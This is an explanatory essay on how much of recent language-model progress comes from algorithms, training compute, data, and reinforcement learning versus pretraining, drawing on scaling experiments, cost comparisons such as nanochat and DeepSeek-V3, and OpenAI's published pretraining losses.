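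Even a precise rate might not answer that question, because researchers measured it while training compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, however fast the measured rate had been. Tadepalli's model does not cover such limits.

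Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. That is faster than the factor of 2.8 a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for efficiency, but half the rate Ho later guessed.

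## Whether the gains come from algorithms, computing power or data

The best-known argument for crediting computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as if the amount available will stay the same. With a fixed amount of computation, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. A few years later, far more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

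Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in what people knew about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used statistical models that did much more calculation, and these won. Sutton sees the same pattern in image recognition, Go and chess. Many chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game and were dismayed when deep search beat the world champion in 1997.

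McCarthy and Sutton drew almost opposite lessons from the same chess programs. McCarthy proposed limiting computing power in competitions. Researchers would then have worked with a fixed amount of it, which Sutton thinks misleads them. But McCarthy wanted to learn how intelligence works, while Sutton was asking which methods end up working best.

Sutton argues against building AI by imitating human thought. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks developers should build in only general methods for discovering such complexity. His objection applies less to neuroscience, because he is mainly criticising what people believe about their own thinking. He lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks still build in, and the design of convolutional networks draws on recordings from the brains of cats.

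Algorithms still get much of the credit in Sutton's account. Search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are algorithms that improve as computation grows. Hand-written rules for recognising speech, by contrast, give the same answers on a computer a thousand times as fast. Computing power therefore drives progress only once someone has found a method that can use it. But *The Bitter Lesson* offers historical examples and no measurements, so it is little help in dividing the credit.

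### One component at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to identify the inventions responsible and divide the gain among them.

They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, the way the model marks each word's position, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. Most single changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and switching between common schedules for the step size made almost no difference.

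They also compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was the leading design for language before 2017. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total gain of 21.7, but they measured a gain of only 7.9 for all the changes together. Some of the components probably solve the same problems, so each adds less when the others are present. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to overestimate progress.

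Gundlach and colleagues took some factors from other studies instead of testing them: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, about 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces. Even with these included, the total is about 76, some 290 times too small to explain 22,000.

### How one invention can look like many

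A second set of experiments may explain the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web text and fitted a scaling law to the best results of each design. The part of the loss above the floor is again proportional to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is training compute and $a$ is the steepness of the line on a logarithmic chart. The steepness was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer improves more with each increase in compute.

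To match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a transformer needs an amount proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.72}$. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore proportional to $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted lines imply roughly these gains:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Gain from using a transformer |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | 26 |
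| $10^{20}$ | 93 |
| $10^{22}$ | 340 |

The transformer is the same invention in every row. If the two lines were parallel, every row would show the same gain. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly parallel lines when they compared the modern transformer with one built from 2017-style components, which had a slope of 0.089. The improvements since 2017 moved the line a little but hardly changed its slope.

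A scale-dependent improvement like this can look like a steady stream of new ideas. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, but kept training larger models. Suppose the extra compute made the transformer's advantage over the LSTM ten times as large. A researcher who assumed that each invention has a fixed value would wrongly conclude that algorithms had improved by a further 39% a year for seven years.

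The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Relative to LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient each year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Someone could therefore measure fast progress against the LSTM for years even if nobody improved on the model designs already in use.

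One commenter under Byrnes's post doubted that the published estimates make this mistake. After 2018, developers trained models of many sizes each year, so a statistical fit can compare older and newer models that used the same compute. If the newer ones were no better, the fit should show no progress. But the commenter conceded that compute and publication date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Byrnes agrees that newer models are much better than older ones trained with the same compute, and disputes only how much of the improvement came from new algorithms.

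### The total up to 2023

The second scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which required no new design. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who built Chinchilla found that it was better to increase both about equally, by around 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had worked with small models, for which the two rules give similar results. Following the older rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

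With these two changes, the reconstruction comes much closer to the published estimate. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the better balance of model size and data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

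These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave a total of about 20,000, partly because it extrapolated further. Its authors' summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describes gains at 2025 compute levels. The latest total implies that training became about 2.1 times as efficient each year, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 2.8. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could be due to better data, untested inventions or errors in the slopes.

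The main weakness of the reconstruction is its reliance on the estimated slopes. The largest LSTM had about 20 million weights and took roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP to train. The reconstruction extrapolates from there to a budget five orders of magnitude larger, where small errors in slope greatly change the result, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check it. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

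The LSTM may also be better than these results suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

Other work supports the idea that the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes tests on a model of about 165 million weights, in which three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. The same team estimated the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold in large training runs. The reconstruction may even understate the role of scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of such designs grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$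 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only $10^{20}$, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Scale-dependent improvements therefore probably produced much of the measured progress up to 2023, but the 3,360 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure also doesn't show whether to credit algorithms or compute, because much of the gain needs both, as in Davidson's example.

### The argument for data

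Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments can't measure the effect of better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. He had seen few algorithmic changes in the field that had a massive impact. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributed almost all of the difference to the data.

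Developers trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. The data for Qwen3 included large amounts of synthetic text, written by other AI models, about mathematics, programming and the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who wandered in from the jungle and Qwen3 to a child whose parents had prepared them for the exam since birth. The second child will do much better without being any more intelligent. Llama 2 would probably still do better on a test about obscure internet forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover that material.

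Companies also spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters. Millidge estimates that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. Some of this money pays doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers. Developers also use copies of popular websites in which agents can practise.

This overlaps with the case for goals, since developers choose such data to improve the abilities they want. It also means that a model may need much less compute to reach a benchmark score, but no less for other tasks.

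Millidge calls his own argument "theoretically just vibes", but Meta's researchers give a similar account of their work. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they report that Llama 3's design differs little from Llama 2's, and they attribute its improved performance mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs.

Millidge also proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the design or the data makes more difference. Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, and trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain,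 so data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

However, each gain is smaller when the other is already present, as with the parts of the transformer. The product of the two gains is 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total.

The result also depends on the test. One newer collection, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 data. It contains scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, much of which probably helped little on benchmarks that mostly use ordinary English prose. A test of programming might have ranked the collections differently.

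Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, because they can learn from almost any text, while small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but harmed sufficiently large ones. If that holds for leading models, the experiment overstates the value of careful selection, but not necessarily the value of new data from experts. Selection also has a limit, because most of the collections were subsets of the same archive of web pages.

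*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the highest scores that models typically reached with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. It then checked whether estimates from earlier models still held for later ones. The estimates held to within 2% on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics the score attainable with the same compute kept rising.

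If pretraining had become several times as efficient for every kind of task, attainable scores should have risen more widely. Developers can easily make and check large amounts of practice material for mathematics, so targeted data and reinforcement learning are plausible explanations. But new algorithms could also have helped more with mathematics than with other subjects.

### Progress with the data held fixed

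Another way to test the argument is to keep the data the same and see how much progress remains. Hans Gundlach, who led the LSTM experiments, did this in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* with the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants all used the same text and roughly the same size of model. He estimates that training became about 1.6 times as efficient each year, close to the 1.58 times that the LSTM experiments imply for runs of about $10^{18}$ FLOP.

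The contest began in 2024, but Gundlach spreads its roughly 30-fold improvement over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. This assumes that the starting program was about as efficient as GPT-2 and that the contestants reproduced the field's progress since then. The estimate is uncertain. For 2019 to 2023, which both studies cover, the contest's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the experiments give only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach thinks some of the contest's tricks don't work for larger models and that the experiments missed some inventions.

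A gain of 1.6 times a year is well below most published rates for training as a whole. When Gundlach includes better data and better use of it, his estimate of the total gain rises from about 30 times to about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. Even so, he doubts that most progress comes from data quality. Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than 30 billion pieces of text, while OpenAI had used about 100 billion, probably by going through a much smaller collection about ten times. Much of the saving may therefore have come from using more fresh text, and Gundlach guesses that better quality alone accounted for a factor of only 2 to 4. He finds the argument for data more convincing for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

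### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips, at a cost of about $43,000. By early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a small public program for training language models, could train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months.

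Byrnes suggests how this factor might break down:

| Cause | Factor | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation (fitting the program to the chips) | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

This split is Byrnes's guess. Only the factor for hardware follows from a published trend, a 30% yearly improvement in computation per dollar. He chose the other three to be plausible and to give the right total, but factors of 8 for algorithms and 5 for data would give the same total. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. He did not check the details and invited others to do so.

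If the split is roughly right, it supports his claim that learning algorithms have improved less than people think. He guesses that improvements to the transformer since 2018, apart from the correction to Kaplan's rule, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He thinks better data had a larger effect on GPT-2's tests, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational pages.

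Commenters on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and its earlier version objected to several of Byrnes's assumptions. One argued that he had overestimated the gains from optimisation, because large training runs from 2019 to 2024 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, which leaves room for less than a twofold improvement. Byrnes partly agreed, but replied that engineers have to keep improving their programs just to maintain efficiency on larger groups of chips. Gundlach estimates a factor of a little over 2 for a similar comparison, but warns that the true value could be negligible or much larger.

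The same commenter thought that Byrnes had underestimated the gains from algorithms, because he relied on experiments that tested only a few of the more than 40 recent inventions, which include Muon and several of DeepSeek's methods. Byrnes raised his estimate in the revised version. Gundlach replied that his team aimed to explain progress only up to 2023, so many of those inventions were outside its scope.

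The commenter also cited DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, which seemed to show a large gain from algorithms. It matched two groups of models from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had learned from about 20 times as much text from books. Without an experiment that separates the effects of algorithms and data, the result is consistent with either explanation.

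Another objection is that data and algorithms are hard to separate. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from games it played against itself, so an algorithm produced its training data. Practice problems with checkable answers were of limited use for language models until researchers had a way to train on them. In such cases, the gains depend on data and algorithms together, so it makes little sense to ask what share came from data alone.

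### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

Nanochat is a small model that reproduces an old result. Better evidence for the role of algorithms comes from comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 with DeepSeek-V3, two large models released within five months of each other in 2024. Josephson compares the chip time the two companies used. The amount of training text for Llama and the compute for DeepSeek-V3 are calculated here from the rule that training compute is about $6ND$.

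| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Weights used for each piece of text | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pieces of training text | About 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | About $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Chip time | 30.84 million hours (H100) | 2.79 million hours (H800) |

DeepSeek used about an eleventh of Meta's chip time, and its chips were H800s, a restricted version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Yet the company reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its model outperformed the other open models of the time and was comparable with leading closed ones such as GPT-4o.

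The amounts of text are similar, so nearly all of the saving in compute comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The model stores what it learns in 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time.

This works well only if the router spreads the text fairly evenly, because otherwise some experts learn little while the chips that hold the popular ones fall behind. Developers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only the router's choice, and after each training step lowered it for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The company also stored many numbers in 8 bits, compressed the information that attention has to keep in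 memory, and ran communication between chips at the same time as calculation.

These are advances in algorithms and engineering, and data alone seems unlikely to have cut the calculation per piece of text by a factor of 11. But data may help to explain why the cheaper model performed so well. DeepSeek trained on different text from Meta's and describes its own as high-quality. In post-training, DeepSeek also distilled from one of its R1 reasoning models, whose training isn't included in the 2.79 million hours. That distillation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek reports that its model was already the strongest open one after pretraining.

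The cost of the final run also understates what the progress required. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million, which assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaves out all earlier research and experiments. Researchers had also used mixture-of-experts designs for years, but Meta chose a standard transformer, so some of the elevenfold difference reflects a choice between known designs rather than progress during 2024.

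DeepSeek needed far less compute than Meta, but Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. If so, the comparison is evidence that both algorithms and computing power contribute to the gains, because the same methods might have achieved much less in a training run a thousand times smaller.

### If compute grows more slowly

Algorithmic improvements that depend on scale make it harder to predict what would happen if training compute grew more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for two explanations of past progress. Perhaps algorithmic progress depends on growing compute and would stagnate without it. Or perhaps researchers favoured methods that work best at large scale because they knew compute was growing, and would find other methods if it weren't.

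Gundlach and colleagues lean towards the first reading. If the largest training runs stayed the same size, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing, and that growth accounts for much of the measured progress. Using the earlier version of their paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have improved 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, instead of 21,400-fold, if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of this slower progress would have come from the transformer. Forethought adds that a legal limit on the size of training runs would therefore slow AI progress more than earlier estimates implied.

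New methods that depend on scale would also be harder to discover. The main benefit of multi-query attention is that it saves memory. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious constraint, so it looked unimportant until models grew. Small tests can also make a method look more useful than it is. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

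The speedrun somewhat supports the second reading, since its contestants found their 31-fold speedup without extra chips. Gundlach saw no clear sign that any of their methods depended strongly on scale. A company with a fixed budget would have the same reason to look for improvements that work at the size it can afford. Ho suspects large improvements of this kind are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already, but he doesn't rule them out.

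Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make faster progress more likely. If different methods become useful at different scales, the small number of major inventions in the past is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at the scale of today's models. Researchers have had only a few years to explore training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and most have never had access to one.

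Better data could also keep progress going by raising a model's abilities without a larger training run, although the value of data may change with scale. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

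## Whether new goals or better pretraining sped up progress from 2022 to 2026

From 2024, the leading AI companies relied much more on reinforcement learning, which gave models the new goal of getting checkable answers right, in addition to predicting text. In early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly, after almost three years in which the loss had hardly changed. Capabilities should have started improving faster after the first change if the choice of goals sets the pace of progress, and after the second if better pretraining does.

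The period from 2022 to 2026 is the most direct test available, because it involves the most capable models rather than small versions of them, and the two changes came far enough apart to compare. It was not designed as an experiment, however, and compute, data and research staff grew throughout.

### Faster progress from 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. Tracked separately, the best reasoning models gained about 14 ECI points a year and the best non-reasoning models about 6.

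OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. The estimated date could easily be off by several months, because only a few models a year set a new record. Or something else may have started the acceleration before reasoning models arrived.

Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully in an April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not commit to an exact rate.

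Progress did not accelerate on the coding benchmark WeirdML, which fits the view that progress speeds up only on the tasks developers train models for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where computers can check the answers. There is much less evidence about other kinds of tasks.

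According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's came more than a year later. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, so the two speed-ups don't combine into a fourfold increase in the pace of the best models. Industry-wide growth in computing power can't easily explain why one company sped up a year before another, but a new training method that one company adopted first can. However, the records for single companies are sparse, and nostalgebraist admits that they are noisy.

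### A goal, an algorithm and longer answers

OpenAI's models from this period come unusually close to a controlled comparison of post-training and pretraining. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. During those months the company also released GPT-4.5, which scaled up pretraining instead, by another factor of 10 according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

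In a December 2026 post, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

More pretraining raised OpenAI's score from 127 to 137, and reinforcement learning raised it from 127 to 149. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are the best evidence that the new goals mattered, because pretraining can't explain why one model outscores another with the same pretraining loss.

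It is much less clear that the new goal caused the faster progress. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use far more computation to answer each question. These changes depend on one another. A reward for correct answers teaches the model to reason at length, which takes more computation, and the extra computation helps little if the model has not learned to reason.

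A hypothetical example shows why the credit is hard to divide. Suppose an ordinary model scores 20% on a test when its answers are short and 25% when they are long, while a model trained on checkable answers scores 30% and 70%. Longer answers alone add 5 points and the new training alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The other 35 points appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

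A company could measure part of this by limiting o3 to answers as short as GPT-4o's, or by letting GPT-4o answer hundreds of times and taking the most common answer. Neither test would separate the goal from the algorithm, because reinforcement learning needs both a reward and a procedure for using it to change the model's weights.

The new goal also depended on earlier pretraining, because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from a reward for success. So the timing in 2024 may have depended on when pretrained models became good enough for the goal to work, even though pretraining loss was flat while the gains arrived.

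### OpenAI's loss record

The second change appears in the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short list of the post's claims. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which had barely changed by GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and says that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

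These numbers look close together because they are logarithms. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 40%. At 0.76 the figure is about 47%. (These are geometric averages, so a few very bad guesses pull them down a lot.)

METR fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the first rate and 11 months at the second. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

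Pretraining research can make progress while the loss stays flat. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that models from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. A company that finds a more efficient method can train a better model of the same size, or an equally good model that is smaller and cheaper to run. OpenAI seems to have mostly chosen cheaper models for a while, so the chart shows no progress in that period even though the loss per unit of compute was improving. Some of the steep fall in 2026 may have come from choosing larger models again.

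In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published that chart, but it would settle much of the question, because a more efficient method would shift the line, while a larger budget would only move a model further along it.

### Why the loss fell

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what more compute could have done. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If every further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, reaching 0.76 would take about 2,500 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used. It would take even more under a scaling law, because each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, or 25-fold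 in two years. At GPT-4.5's rate of improvement, that would cover only about two-fifths of the drop from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76.

This calculation depends on GPT-4.5 having been a typical run. If the run was disappointing, ten times the compute would normally be worth more than 0.034, and compute could explain more of the progress that followed. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has fixed them.

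Anthropic's figures suggest that fast progress does not require enormous training runs. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Meta had already used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Yet Anthropic's best models improved a great deal in between, and an unreleased one from November 2026 has a much lower loss still.

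gw's explanation, that OpenAI released two years of stored-up research at once, fits the calendar well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. That is close to METR's break in February. gw estimates that five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2's base model, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. There was time for one or two larger runs that used the same improvements and the chips OpenAI had accumulated, with no need for research itself to have become faster.

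Anthropic's losses provide a partial check on whether OpenAI's fall came from clearing a backlog. If it did, a company that had never stopped improving its pretraining should show a smaller change. METR found roughly that when Anthropic published its losses. They also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies test on different code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A backlog at OpenAI also can't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall somewhat faster.

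The backlog explains when progress sped up more than why. The stored-up research presumably consisted of better algorithms and better data, so people who credit algorithms can accept all of gw's account.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so putting more code into the training mix could have lowered the loss without necessarily improving the models at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection, and Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the dull choices that may still bring gains. However, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the organisation Aether, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three correlated strongly, so the models in his sample that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well too.

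AI-assisted research more plausibly explains why the fall continued than why it began. A model that finished pretraining around February 2026 must have relied on experiments from the previous year or two, when AI agents could do much less. Agents could have contributed more to later training runs.

Another problem with the measurement is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser cuts a sample into 1,000 pieces and the new one into 950. An equally good model would have the same total penalty spread over fewer pieces, so a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then understate the real improvement. Correcting for this would make the flat part of the chart less flat, but it would not remove the steep part unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again in 2026, to one that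 cuts text into more pieces.

The test sample is also small, as OpenAI admits, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this because every model faced the same sample, so an unusually easy one would have helped them all. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a company could change its training in ways that raise the loss without making the model weaker. He was objecting to loss as the basis for a safety limit, but his point also means that a small difference in loss between two models may reflect how OpenAI built them rather than how good they are.

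None of these problems seems large enough to produce a drop from 0.90 to 0.76. Pretraining at OpenAI almost certainly improved much faster in 2026, through some mixture of larger runs and earlier research that was first applied in them. Without the compute figures, we can only guess how much each contributed.

### No matching break in capabilities

Progress doesn't seem to have sped up in early 2026, as it should have if better pretraining sets the pace. METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own capability index. The best scores rose from 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, which is roughly 15 points a year, close to the 14 of the preceding period.

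Taken at face value, this result supports the view that new goals sped up progress. Progress nearly doubled when the training goal changed, even though loss stayed flat, and it hardly changed when loss began to fall several times faster.

Three METR researchers proposed another explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time. Benchmarks let models write thousands of pieces before they answer, and models differ in how well they use this intermediate text. According to Techkoll, METR's hypothesis is that the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

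The second ability could matter without affecting loss. Suppose an answer takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will get all 100 right in about 37% of attempts. If it learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes, that rises to 61%, even though its first guess at each step is no better. OpenAI likewise says that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity.

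This would explain why scores rose while loss was flat. It would also explain why they did not rise faster once loss began to fall, but only if the other ability was by then improving more slowly. That is plausible, because the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning may have brought larger gains than later increases did. In that case, better pretraining kept progress from slowing down. But a chart of total capability can't show whether this happened or better pretraining made no difference.

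The indexes may also miss some progress. OpenAI says its model with a loss of 0.76 produced new mathematical results that earlier models could not, and benchmarks whose questions already have known answers measure that ability poorly. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But the models that produced the mathematical results had also been post-trained, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either. A few months is also a short time to detect a change of slope, since Epoch AI needed two years of scores on each side of the 2024 change to describe it.

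### Equal losses, different abilities

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 covers one company at one time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate more generally how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download them and measure their loss on the same text.

He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. For each he needed an ECI score and access to the base model, the version that exists after pretraining and before post-training. He measured loss on nine collections of text that were all too recent for any of the models to have trained on, and corrected for their different tokenisers. Then he fitted

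$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The constant $c$ is the number of points that models gain each year when their loss stays the same. Its estimated value is 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so $c$ equals 52% of their yearly gain, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

So about half of the recent progress in open models would have happened even if loss had stayed constant. Improvements in pretraining, whether from compute, algorithms or data, would account for roughly the other half. Ivanov was interested in OpenAI's proposal that companies agree to limit how low their losses go, and concludes that, if the result carries over, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

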